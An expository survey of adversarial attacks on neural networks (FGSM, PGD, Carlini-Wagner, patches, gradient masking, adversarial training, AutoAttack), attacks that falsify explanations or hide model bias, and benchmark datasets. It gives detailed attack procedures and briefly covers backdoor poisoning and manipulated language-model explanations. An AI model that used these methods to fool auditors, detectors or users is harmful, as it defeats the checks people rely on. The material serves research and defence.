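# Adversarial attacks on neural networks and what they mean for trusting explanations

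## Adversarial attacks, explanations and fairness measures: the basic ideas

An adversarial attack is a deliberate change, often a very small one, that makes a machine-learning system misbehave. The attacker may alter a single input, such as a photograph, or tamper with the data or model behind the system. Research on these attacks developed alongside explainable artificial intelligence, a separate field whose methods show which parts of an input led to a model's output. The two fields overlap when someone offers an explanation as evidence that a model is robust or fair, because an attacker can target the explanation as well as the prediction.

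### A classifier, its scores and its gradient

Most of this work concerns classifiers, models that sort inputs into a fixed set of classes. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes a neural-network classifier as a function that takes a list of numbers, x, and returns one number per class. For a greyscale image, the inputs are pixel intensities between 0 (black) and 1 (white). For a loan application, they are the entries in one row of a table, such as income, debts and age. The network passes x through a series of layers, each of which multiplies its input by weights, adds constants and applies a simple non-linear function. The weights and constants are the model's parameters. The final layer produces a raw score for each class, called a logit. The softmax function then converts the logits into positive numbers that add up to one, which people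 read as probabilities. The predicted label is the class with the highest number.

The gradient of a class score with respect to the input is a list of numbers, one per input feature. Each number is the rate at which the score changes when that feature increases slightly and the others stay fixed. For an image, an attacker can use this list to choose which pixels to change and in which direction, and someone who wants an explanation can use it to see which pixels matter.

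### Adversarial examples and threat models

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) formally defines an adversarial example. Given a natural input x, a distance measure D and a small number ε, called the perturbation budget, an altered input x′ is an adversarial example if D(x, x′) ≤ ε and the model misclassifies x′. The definition assumes that changes this small never alter the true class. For example, a slightly speckled photograph of a dog still shows a dog. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model outputs the label the attacker chose in advance.

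Researchers usually measure the distance with one of three norms:

- L0 counts the features that differ.
- L2 is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, in other words ordinary straight-line distance.
- L∞ is the largest change to any single feature.

The L0, L2 and L∞ norms can give very different sizes for the same change. In an image of 28 by 28 pixels, turning one black pixel white gives a distance of 1 under all three norms. Shifting every pixel by 0.1 gives an L∞ distance of only 0.1, but an L2 distance of 2.8 and an L0 distance of 784. A budget of 0.1 is therefore meaningful only if the norm is specified. Carlini and Wagner concede that none of the three matches human perception perfectly.

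The norm and the budget describe what an attacker may change. A full threat model also covers the attacker's goals and knowledge. An attacker with white-box access knows the model's parameters and can compute gradients, while one with black-box access sees only outputs, which may be probabilities or just the label. The number of queries is sometimes limited too. Carlini and colleagues advise anyone testing a defence to assume that the attacker knows exactly how the defence works, a long-standing rule in security engineering.

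Adversarial attacks can find rare failures that random noise would probably miss, although random noise is much easier to test. If a system fails once in a billion trials, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault, whereas an attacker searches for it. Robust accuracy, the usual summary of such a search, is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. It is an upper bound on the model's accuracy under the worst possible attack within that budget, since a better attack might find failures that the first one missed.

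Real attackers need not keep their changes within a norm bound. Someone disguising malware cares whether the altered program still does its damage, and the number of changed bytes may be irrelevant. Carlini and colleagues call norm-bounded threat models "highly limited" but defend them because a model that fails such a test will almost certainly fail against realistic attacks too, even though a model that passes may still fail against them.

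### Explanations of a single prediction

The most common kind of explanation is an attribution, which gives each input feature a score for how much it contributed to one prediction. A heatmap of these scores over an image's pixels is called a saliency map. Four attribution methods recur in the literature on attacks. Below, f(x) is the model's score for the class in question, and b is a baseline input that stands for "nothing there", such as an all-black image.

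- **Simple gradient.** The attribution of feature i is ∂f/∂xᵢ, the gradient at x.
- **Integrated gradients.** The attribution is (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(b + α(x − b)) dα. In words: average the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiply by how far the feature moved. The attributions add up to f(x) − f(b).
- **LIME.** Make many altered copies of x, run the model on each, give the copies nearest to x the most weight, and fit a simple linear model to the results. Its coefficients are the attributions.
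- **SHAP.** Let v(S) be the model's expected output when it has only the features in the set S. The attribution is φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], where d is the number of features and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. This is the Shapley value of game theory: the average change in output when feature i joins, over all the orders in which the features could arrive.

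A toy model shows how much the methods can disagree even when each is calculated correctly. Let f = x₁²x₂, with both features equal to 1 and a baseline of zero. The simple gradient gives the features scores of 2 and 1. Integrated gradients gives 2/3 and 1/3. SHAP, with absent features set to zero, gives 1/2 and 1/2. LIME's scores depend on where its altered copies of the input lie, and are near 2 and 1 if the copies are close to the input.

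Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions. They cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 would mean the same ordering of features). Methods can disagree this much without any attack, so disagreement between explanations is weak evidence of tampering.

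SHAP's v(S) involves a further, implicit choice. A neural network cannot run with features missing, so the method has to fill them in. One option is to draw the missing values from other people's records, which can produce a 19-year-old applicant with 30 years of employment. The other is to draw only values that are plausible given the known features, which is harder to estimate. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two options agree only when the features are independent of one another. Realistic inputs occupy a small part of the input space, called the data manifold, and the 19-year-old with 30 years of employment lies outside it. LIME's copies can also fall outside it. The explanation then depends partly on how the model treats applicants who could never exist, which whoever built the model controls.

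A counterfactual explanation method searches for the closest input x′ that would receive the decision a person wanted, and presents the difference between x′ and the original input as advice. Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2021), in *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples*, give the example of a rejected borrower who learns that a higher income would have secured the loan. This search is mathematically almost the same as a targeted adversarial attack. Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, distinguish the two by purpose, since counterfactuals are used to interpret the model and adversarial examples to deceive it.

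### Two measures of group fairness

Fairness measures are calculated from a model's decisions, not the reasons for them. Suppose a bank uses a model to assess 100 loan applicants from each of two groups, and we know which of them can repay.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, of those who would repay | 48 of 60 | 24 of 30 |
| Approved, of those who would default | 8 of 40 | 14 of 70 |
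| Approved, of all applicants | 56 of 100 | 38 of 100 |

Demographic parity requires the same share of each group to receive the favourable decision. Here the shares are 56% and 38%, a demographic parity gap of 18 percentage points. Equalised odds requires the groups to have equal approval rates among people who would repay, and also among people who would default. In both groups the model approves 80% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would default, so it meets equalised odds exactly. The same decisions pass one test and fail the other because the groups differ in the share of members who would repay. Which test the bank ought to meet cannot be settled by calculation. A practical problem is that a real lender never finds out whether the people it turned away would have repaid.

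Neither measure shows how the model reached its decisions. A model that is not given an applicant's sex can still produce a large gap through occupation or working hours, and a model that does use sex can happen to produce no gap. This is one reason auditors also use attributions.

### The robustness scenario and the fairness scenario

Case studies of explanations tend to follow one of two patterns. In the robustness scenario, a researcher takes an input that the classifier labels correctly and alters it, within a set limit, until the predicted label changes. The researcher then compares the explanation for the wrong label with the explanation for the original prediction, hoping to find the features that the attack exploited.

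In the fairness scenario, a model makes decisions about people or places from a table of data, and an auditor wants to know whether it relies on a protected attribute, such as sex or race. The auditor computes attributions and checks where that attribute ranks. Baniecki and Biecek reproduce a case in which a classifier predicts rates of violent crime in US communities and relies on a feature named "Race % White". An accurate explanation ranks that feature first.

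The scenarios differ in who has a motive to cheat. The adversary in the robustness scenario is typically an outsider who controls little besides the input. In the fairness scenario it may be the model's owner, who knows everything about the system and may well supply the explanations. This knowledge matters because most attacks on explanations assume knowledge of the model's architecture, its weights and the explanation method, as Pachl, Langer and colleagues found in *A View on Vulnerabilites*, a survey of literature up to March 2024. They name developers and malicious insiders as the likely attackers. Outsiders may now need less knowledge, since *eXIAA* (2025) proposes a black-box attack on explanations that applies to any type of model.

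### Four outcomes of an attack on an input

An altered input can change the prediction, the explanation, both or neither. Vadillo and colleagues examined how these outcomes affect a person who sees the input, the label and the explanation together.

In the first case, an attack changes the explanation but not the prediction. Pachl and colleagues describe a CT scan on which the diagnosis stays the same but the highlighted region moves, so a radiologist takes a biopsy from the wrong place. Vadillo and colleagues imagine a bank that is right to refuse a loan but gives a false reason, so the applicant tries to fix the wrong problem. Such attacks can also hide discrimination or create a false appearance of it. Accuracy checks will not catch any of this, because every label is correct. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) extends the question to vision-language models, which handle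 images and text together.

When an attack changes the prediction but not the explanation, the user sees a familiar, sensible-looking heatmap beside a wrong label and may accept both. But an explanation that still fits the true class may clash with the false one, so Vadillo and colleagues suggest that the attacker look for an ambiguous explanation that fits either class. This outcome is the worst of the four for an investigator in the robustness scenario, because the explanation of the error looks like the explanation of a correct answer.

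If both the prediction and the explanation change, the new explanation may support the wrong label and make the user more confident in it. But a changed explanation can also be accurate, because the model may really be responding to different pixels in the altered image, which is what the investigator wanted to learn. Telling these cases apart requires evidence from outside the explanation. Vadillo and colleagues consider an explanation that fits neither the true class nor the predicted one the hardest to keep a human from noticing.

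The user's expertise also matters. Any of these attacks can fool someone who doesn't know the subject. An expert will notice an obvious error, so the attacker has to rely on ambiguous cases, such as a photograph of two objects.

If neither the label nor the explanation changes, the attack has failed, but this is reassuring only about that attack at that budget. *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications* (2026) reports tests of a classifier on phishing websites against attacks on the label and, separately, on the explanation. It leaves open whether the system would withstand attackers who adapt their method to its explanations.

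### What the attacker changes

Attackers can interfere with more than inputs. Baniecki and Biecek reviewed more than 50 papers and classified attacks by what the attacker changes, writing x for a single input, X for a dataset, f for the model and g for the explanation method.

| What changes | Notation | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| Input | x → x′ | Perturbs one input so that its explanation changes and its prediction does not |
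| Data | X → X′ | Poisons the training data, or selects a biased sample from which to compute the explanation |
| Model | f → f′ | Adjusts the parameters, or substitutes another model, so that explanations change while predictions stay nearly the same |
| Explanation | g → g′ | Presents a different account of the same model, one that still matches its predictions closely |

The survey's catalogue of published attacks lists altered inputs under "data", but its notation distinguishes a single input x from a dataset X. This distinction is useful because a perturbed input distorts the explanation of one prediction, whereas an altered dataset can distort a summary of the model's overall behaviour or change what the model learns. Some attacks combine several changes. To plant a backdoor, for instance, an attacker typically poisons the training data so that the trained model reacts to a trigger,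 and later adds the trigger to an input. In one example from the survey, a network labels a picture "otter" with or without a small sticker, but the sticker completely changes the heatmap.

In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) instead sort attacks on AI systems by the type of system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Their scheme helps a security team work out when an attack could happen. Baniecki and Biecek's scheme is more useful to someone who has been given an explanation, because it lists what that person would have to check.

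Attacks that change only the explanation require the least technical skill. *When AI Persuades* (2026) reports a study with 205 participants in which the attack reframed a language model's explanations for incorrect recommendations without changing the model's underlying computation. Users who relied on the explanation trusted the manipulated versions nearly as much as ordinary ones. The effect was strongest when participants struggled to verify the answer.

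## 2013 to today: input changes that make a network misclassify

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues showed that a network with high accuracy on test images can misclassify images almost identical to them, which had seemed safe to rule out before. They searched for the small change to an image that would most increase the network's error, and found changes that people could hardly see. In one example, which *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) reproduces, the image classifier AlexNet labels a slightly altered photograph of a dog "ostrich". The same change could also fool a second network trained on different images, so the fault was not specific to one training run.

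Szegedy and colleagues picked a wrong label t and minimised c·‖x′ − x‖₂² + loss(x′, t), where x is the original image and x′ is the altered one. The loss is small when the network gives t a high probability, and the constant c sets how heavily the distance between the images is penalised. They repeated the calculation with different values of c to find the closest image that the network classified as t. According to *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), they described such images as "blind spots" and observed that sampling random points near an image is an inefficient way to find them.

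Security researchers reached a similar result in the same year. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first presented in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) used the gradient to attack classifiers. Each step moves the input in the direction that lowers its "malicious" score. If the input is then too far from the original, the attacker pulls it back to the edge of the allowed region. They first altered a handwritten 3 so that a simple linear classifier labelled it a 7, changing the image by at most 5,000 grey levels in total, an average of about 6 out of 255 per pixel.

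They mainly targeted software that detects malicious PDF files by counting keywords. Deleting content from a PDF can break it, so they allowed the attacker only to add keywords. After 5 to 10 additions, a linear detector missed almost every malicious file. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018) credits this work with the first evidence that attackers could also evade non-linear malware detectors in this way.

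The neural networks in the PDF experiment at first looked much safer. Their scores were almost flat around most malicious files, so the gradient was close to zero and the attack stopped after a few steps. Biggio and colleagues then added a term to the attack that pulled each file towards known legitimate ones, and many of the stalled attacks succeeded. The flat scores had made the networks harder to attack by following the gradient, but no more secure.

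### The linear example and the fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that adversarial examples arise because deep networks are too linear. Earlier explanations had blamed the networks' extreme non-linearity.

A linear classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight, then adds up the results and a constant b to give a score, s = w·x + b. The logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) turns the score into a probability. If an attacker may change every pixel by at most ε, they can lower the score the most by subtracting ε from each pixel with a positive weight and adding ε to each pixel with a negative one. With n pixels and an average absolute weight of m, the score falls by ε × m × n.

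Take an image of 784 pixels, a mean absolute weight of 0.05 and a budget of 0.1. The score moves by 0.1 × 0.05 × 784 = 3.92. A score of 2, which is a probability of 0.88, becomes −1.92, a probability of 0.13. No pixel has changed by more than a tenth of its range, but all 784 changes push the same way. (The calculation ignores the fact that a black pixel cannot get any darker, which would reduce the effect somewhat.)

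Random noise of the same size changes the score far less. If every weight has magnitude 0.05 and each pixel moves up or down by 0.1 at random, most of the changes cancel out and the score typically moves by about 0.1 × 0.05 × √784 = 0.14. The attack moves the score 28 times as far, and this ratio grows with the number of pixels.

Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned that if deep networks behave almost linearly near an input, the same trick should work on them, with the gradient in place of the weights. This is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

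1. Run the image x through the network and compute the loss L(θ, x, y), which is large when the network with parameters θ gives the true label y a low probability.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel.
3. Discard the sizes of those numbers and keep their signs.
4. Set x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)), and clip any pixel that has left the valid range.

The attack needs only one gradient calculation. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, a budget of 0.25 made one type of neural network misclassify 89.4% of the test images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. This budget is large, but people can still read the digits. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Goodfellow and colleagues changed a network's label for a photograph with a budget of 0.007, which they say corresponds to the smallest bit in an 8-bit image.

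### Projected gradient descent

FGSM measures the gradient once, at the original image, and then takes the largest step the budget allows. If the loss curves along the way, the step may end somewhere unhelpful. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small steps and measures the gradient afresh at each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack for testing defences:

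1. Start from a random point within the budget around x.
2. Move every pixel by a small amount α in the direction that increases the loss.
3. If any pixel is now more than ε from its original value, move it back to the limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.

In symbols, xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α·sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y))), where Π is the correction in step 3. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01 and a budget of 0.3. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, they trained with 7 steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255.

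Projected gradient descent (PGD) could easily get stuck at a poor solution. To find out whether it did, Madry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at widely separated points, but their final losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. The researchers conjectured from this that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD, though they conceded that a much more damaging input might still exist in an isolated spot.

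### The Carlini-Wagner attack

FGSM and PGD fix a budget and look for the most damaging input within it. Carlini and Wagner turned the problem round and looked for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label t. The L2 version of their attack minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c·f(x + δ), where f(x′) = max(maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ, −κ).

Here δ is the change to the image and Z(x′)ᵢ is the logit for class i. The function f compares the target's logit with the highest of the others. It is positive while another class is ahead and stops falling once the target leads by κ, a margin that the attacker sets. The attack then proceeds as follows:

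1. Write each pixel of the altered image as ½(tanh w + 1). This expression always lies between 0 and 1, so the attacker can vary w freely and never produce an invalid pixel.
2. For a fixed c, adjust w by gradient descent, for up to 10,000 steps.
3. If the attack fails, raise c. If it succeeds, lower c to look for a smaller change. Carlini and Wagner used 20 rounds of this search.
4. Round the pixels to the 256 values that an image file can store, and repair the attack if the rounding breaks it.

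The attack's strength depends largely on the choice of f. Carlini and Wagner compared seven objectives and found a threefold difference in quality between the best and the worst. The poor ones used the softmax probabilities, which barely change while the network is confident. For one of these objectives, the average gradient was about a millionth near the original image and a half near the adversarial one, so no single value of c worked for the whole search. Logits do not flatten out like this. In an extreme case, Carlini and Wagner made an ImageNet network misclassify images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

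### Attacks without the target's gradient, and visible patches

An attacker who cannot compute the target's gradients can train a substitute model and attack that instead. In the PDF experiment, Biggio and colleagues collected 100 files, labeled them with the target detector, trained their own classifier on those labels and attacked it. The resulting files evaded the target only slightly less often than files made with full knowledge of it. Biggio and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew which keywords the detector counted and what type of classifier it was, so this was not a pure black-box attack. Attacking a substitute works because adversarial examples transfer, meaning that an input built to fool one model often fools another trained for the same task.

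The adversarial patch, introduced in 2017, drops the requirement that the change be hard to see. *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks* (2019) describes it as an attack that may alter pixels as much as necessary within a small region of the image. A sticker is the physical equivalent. Patches fall outside the L∞ budgets used in most robustness tests, so a good score on those tests is little evidence that a network can withstand them. Tables of personal data need different limits again, because categorical fields such as marital status can't be changed by small amounts.

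### Why adversarial examples exist

*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) proposed a rival to the linear account, which it described as "currently generally accepted". The linear account had good evidence behind it. Goodfellow and colleagues found that wrong labels persisted over wide ranges of ε along the gradient-sign direction, whereas an attacker would have to hit precise points if adversarial examples were rare accidents in a highly irregular function. They also tested a shallow linear classifier on adversarial examples built for a deep network. When both models were wrong, they predicted the same class 84.6% of the time, as one would expect if the deep network had learned something close to the linear classifier's weights.

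The strict form of the linear theory is less well supported. Modern networks usually consist of many linear pieces joined together, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) counts exactly how many pieces lie along a line through an input. An image and its FGSM counterpart lay on different pieces, and the attack direction crossed more joins than a random direction did. The paper treats this as a refutation of the linear theory, which seems too strong, because a line with many slight bends can still be nearly straight. Carlini and Wagner measured the target class's logit on the way from an image to its adversarial version and found that it changed mostly linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. Linearity remains a good approximation for small perturbation budgets. For larger ones, Mądry and colleagues found that perturbations drifted away from the gradient, and some pointed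 against it.

The linear account explains how small changes add up, but not why a network would put weight on faint patterns that people ignore. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, answered that these patterns predict the label. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number. For two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive, meaning that it tends to agree with the label. It is robust if the average stays positive even when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every input. A useful feature that fails this second test is non-robust. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a network learns both robust and non-robust features.

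To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which every label looked wrong:

1. Take a training image, say of a dog, and choose another class, say cat.
2. Add a small adversarial perturbation so that an ordinary network classifies the image as a cat.
3. File the image, which still looks like a dog to any person, under "cat".
4. Do this for the whole training set, train a new network on the result, and test it on normal, correctly labelled images.

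The new network scored 63.3% on CIFAR-10, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a network trained on the original data. It would have learned nothing useful if the perturbations were meaningless glitches.

In that version they chose the new class at random for each image. A second version used a fixed rule, such as labelling every dog a cat. A network that relied on visible shapes would then call a normal test dog a cat, but accuracy on normal test images was still 43.7%. This result is more convincing than the first, because with random labels some visible information can leak through the perturbations. Ilyas and colleagues cite Gabriel Goh's estimate that such leakage accounts for a small amount of accuracy.

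They also ran the experiment in reverse, using a network that already resisted attacks to build images containing mainly the features it relied on. Ordinary training on these images produced a fairly robust network, although the training included no attacks. The theory also fits the fact that attacks transfer between networks. Two networks trained on similar data will pick up similar non-robust features, so a perturbation that alters those features will fool both. Architectures that learned more from the mislabelled images were also more vulnerable to attacks transferred from the original network.

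The experiments show that adversarial perturbations can carry real information about the classes, but not that every adversarial example works this way. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed some from which a new network could learn nothing that generalised. Because Ilyas and colleagues had extracted non-robust features from networks trained on labels, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) examines whether these features are useful in any broader sense, and concludes that they are not.

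There is also evidence that some perturbations contain features people can recognise. Perturbations from a single network resemble noise, but *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) averaged those that many networks produced for the same image and found recognisable shapes, including parts of a frog. The paper does not rule out other causes. Another account attributes the vulnerability to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) studies the vulnerability mathematically.

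The feature account describes what a network learns and the linear account describes how an attacker exploits it, so the two are compatible. The feature account matters more for anyone who relies on explanations. If a network uses patterns that people cannot recognise, an accurate explanation of its prediction will highlight those patterns and make little sense to people. An explanation that highlights something recognisable, such as a dog's ears, may leave out much of what the network used. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as models rely on non-robust features, nobody should expect explanations that are both meaningful to people and faithful to the model.

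### Adversarial training

The most direct defence is to train on attacked inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with FGSM, weighting the loss on normal and attacked images equally. On MNIST with a budget of 0.25, the error rate under attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, but they measured this with the same attack they had used in training.

Mądry and colleagues put the goal in a form that does not depend on any particular attack:

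minθ E[ max‖δ‖≤ε L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

In the inner maximization, the attacker takes the weights θ as given and looks for the perturbation δ within the budget that makes the loss as large as possible. In the outer minimization, the defender chooses the weights that make this worst-case loss as small as possible on average over the data (E). If the defender could solve the whole problem and the resulting loss were close to zero, no perturbation within the budget would succeed, whatever method the attacker used.

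In practice, nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so the defender approximates it with PGD. For each batch of training images, PGD finds strong perturbations, and an ordinary training step then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. PGD then computes new perturbations for the next batch using the updated weights. With seven steps of PGD, each batch needs several times as much computation as in normal training.

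A weak inner attack can make adversarial training fail. When Mądry and colleagues trained with FGSM at large budgets, the networks learned to handle the narrow set of images that FGSM produces but had no resistance to PGD. The problem persists in forms of adversarial training that use less compute, where a sudden loss of robustness during training is usually called *catastrophic overfitting*. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports that its fast method avoided this loss only half the time without an added safeguard. With the safeguard, all four runs on CIFAR-10 succeeded.

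Network size also matters, because a boundary that keeps a whole box around each image on the correct side has to be more complicated than one that only separates the images. Small networks trained against PGD predicted the same class for every image.

The best CIFAR-10 network in the 2017 study classified 87.3% of normal images correctly. With a budget of 8/255, its accuracy fell to 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty steps. Testing it only with FGSM would have overstated its robustness by at least ten percentage points. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, accuracy was still 89.3% under the strongest attack tried. Budgets much larger than that soon become meaningless, because at 0.5 an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey.

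Adversarial training remains the basis of most robust image classifiers. Whether it also makes their explanations more reliable is a separate question.

### Defences that only hid the gradient

Many other defences seemed to work and then failed against a better attack. Defensive distillation is the classic case. The defender trains a network whose logits are divided by a constant T before the softmax, records its output probabilities, trains a second network to reproduce them, and then removes the division by T. Its inventors reported that this reduced the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

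A defence can make FGSM fail without making the network any safer. Suppose a network has two classes and the correct class's logit leads by 2, which gives that class a probability of 0.88. Multiplying all the logits by 20 keeps them in the same order for every input, so every label is the same and every adversarial example still works. But the lead is now 40, and the probability of the wrong class is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. When the computer calculates the gradient of the loss, it rounds the correct class's probability to exactly 1 and returns zero. The sign of zero is zero, so FGSM leaves the image unchanged and the defender records a failed attack.

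Distillation had a similar effect. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, found that it made the inputs to the softmax very large. They scaled those inputs back down, made two other small changes to a standard attack, and got the label they wanted on 96.4% of MNIST images while altering 4.7% of the pixels on average. Their later attacks, which use logits and so avoid the problem, succeeded on every image. They also found that adversarial examples with a large margin κ, built on an undefended network, transferred to the distilled one, which would have been enough to show that the defence fails without using any gradient from the distilled network.

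Researchers call this effect gradient masking. In 2018 Anish Athalye joined Carlini and Wagner in a broader critique of defences that rely on what they called obfuscated gradients. The flat scores in the 2013 PDF experiment were an accidental example of this effect. One warning sign is a network that resists white-box attacks but is fooled by black-box ones, since an attacker who knows more should never do worse. *Auto-ART* (2026), a framework for automated robustness testing, compares the two kinds of attack before its main evaluation.

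### AutoAttack and current robust accuracy

Developers were testing their own defences with attacks they had chosen and tuned themselves, and a badly tuned attack made a defence look better than it was. In 2020 Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs little tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different loss functions. The third, FAB, searches for the nearest point with a different label. The fourth, Square, makes random square-shaped changes and keeps those that bring the network closer to an error. Square doesn't use gradients, so masking them does not stop it. An image counts as correctly classified only if the network still labels it correctly under all four attacks.

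AutoAttack's design makes results comparable and catches the most common mistakes. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes it as "widely considered" the most reliable benchmark of its kind, and RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models, uses it to rank entries. Agreement among the four attacks can also suggest that a model's gradients are sound. The *Catastrophic Overfitting* study, for example, found that FAB and Square added nothing to the two PGD variants on its models. But a fixed set of attacks cannot adapt to a new defence, so a good AutoAttack score is only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy.

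*VanillaBench* (2026) reports that robust models correctly classify 82% to 94% of normal CIFAR-10 images and 27% to 64% under AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255. *Auto-ART* lists ten leaderboard models with scores from 43.21% to 70.69%, the highest from a 2023 model. The top scores in the two papers differ, and neither is necessarily the current record. Robustness has still clearly improved since 2017, when Mądry and colleagues reported 45.8% on an easier test than AutoAttack.

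On ImageNet the usual budget is half as large, 4/255. *VanillaBench* reports robust accuracies of 26% to 64%. One of the stronger models, MeanSparse Swin-L, classifies 78.80% of normal images correctly and 62.12% under attack. Changes of at most 4 grey levels in 255 therefore make the model misclassify about 17 more images in every 100, in addition to the 21 it already gets wrong.

These percentages mean little without their perturbation budgets. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports AutoAttack results for a modest CIFAR-10 network trained with PGD. Accuracy was 47% at a budget of 8/255, 33% at 12/255, 22% at 16/255 and 11% at 32/255, where random guessing would score 10%.

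Robustness also still reduces accuracy on unaltered images. At the standard CIFAR-10 budget, *VanillaBench* found no robust model that matched that accuracy in an ordinary model with the same architecture, and the gaps for direct matches ranged from 4.8 to 7.8 percentage points. This fits the feature account, since a network that has to ignore non-robust features gives up some information that predicts the label. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), a study of robust ImageNet classifiers including 17 from RobustBench, concludes that a robust network does not necessarily sort images as a person would.

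### Vision-language models

Researchers now also apply adversarial training to vision-language models. Much of this work concerns CLIP, a model that places images and captions in a shared numerical space. Many larger systems use its image encoder to process images, so an attacker who shifts an image's position in that space can mislead every system built on CLIP. *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (2026) cites several studies that retrain the image encoder on attacked images without labels, including *Sim-CLIP* (2026). It also cites a study arguing that the text encoder needs the same protection.

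Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet is a poor guide to how well vision-language models resist attacks. A classifier picks one label from a fixed list, so its errors are easy to count. A vision-language model may describe an altered photograph correctly but answer a question about it incorrectly, so the tester has to decide which of those outputs the attacker was trying to change.

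## The datasets used in case studies and how an attack is set up on each

An attack's success rate depends on the data as well as the model. Most case studies of explanations use the same eight datasets, four image and four tabular, and the two kinds need quite different attacks.

### Four image datasets

MNIST dates from 1998 and contains 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels and labelled with its digit. A network can learn it in minutes, so researchers often use it to check that a new attack or explanation method works at all. Networks trained on it are also unusually easy to defend, because most pixels are close to black or white and rounding them can undo small changes.

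CIFAR-10, from 2009, has 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as frogs and trucks. The small images keep the compute needed for adversarial training manageable, which is why so many published robust accuracies are for CIFAR-10. They are less suited to heatmaps because they contain little detail to highlight.

ImageNet also dates from 2009, but most researchers use the name for the version from a 2012 competition, which has about 1.28 million training photographs and 50,000 validation photographs in 1,000 classes. A typical network receives a crop of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers across the three colour channels. Researchers who study saliency maps favour ImageNet because a viewer can see whether a map highlights, for example, a dog or the grass behind it.

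CelebA (2015) contains about 200,000 photographs of celebrity faces, each with 40 yes-or-no labels such as "smiling", "eyeglasses", "male" and "young". It is the only one of the four datasets with obvious protected attributes. A researcher can train a network to detect smiles, then check whether the heatmap covers the mouth or whether the network makes more mistakes for one sex. The labels for sex and age record how a face looked to someone else, which limits what such a comparison can establish.

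### Four tabular datasets

| Dataset and year of release | Size | Label | Protected attributes in common use |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit (1994) | 1,000 loans, 20 features | Whether the borrower kept to the contract | Sex, age |
| Adult (1996) | 48,842 people, 14 features | Income above $50,000 | Sex, race |
| Communities and Crime (2009) | 1,994 US communities, over 120 features | Rate of violent crime | Racial make-up of the community |
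| COMPAS (2016) | About 7,000 defendants, features vary by study | New arrest within two years | Race, sex |

Case studies of lending usually use the German Credit dataset, whose features include the borrower's savings, the purpose of the loan and the time spent in the current job. They use it to test whether an auditor can tell that a model relies on sex, or to generate advice for rejected applicants. The Adult dataset comes from a US census survey and covers education, occupation, marital status and working hours. Researchers mostly use it to compare a model's decisions for men and women and to test methods of reducing the difference.

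Each row in Communities and Crime describes a community. Features such as the percentage of white residents apply to the community as a whole, so a gap in a model's results between communities doesn't measure how the model treats individuals. The dataset is popular in work on attributions because many of its features carry overlapping information, which makes it hard for a method to divide credit between them.

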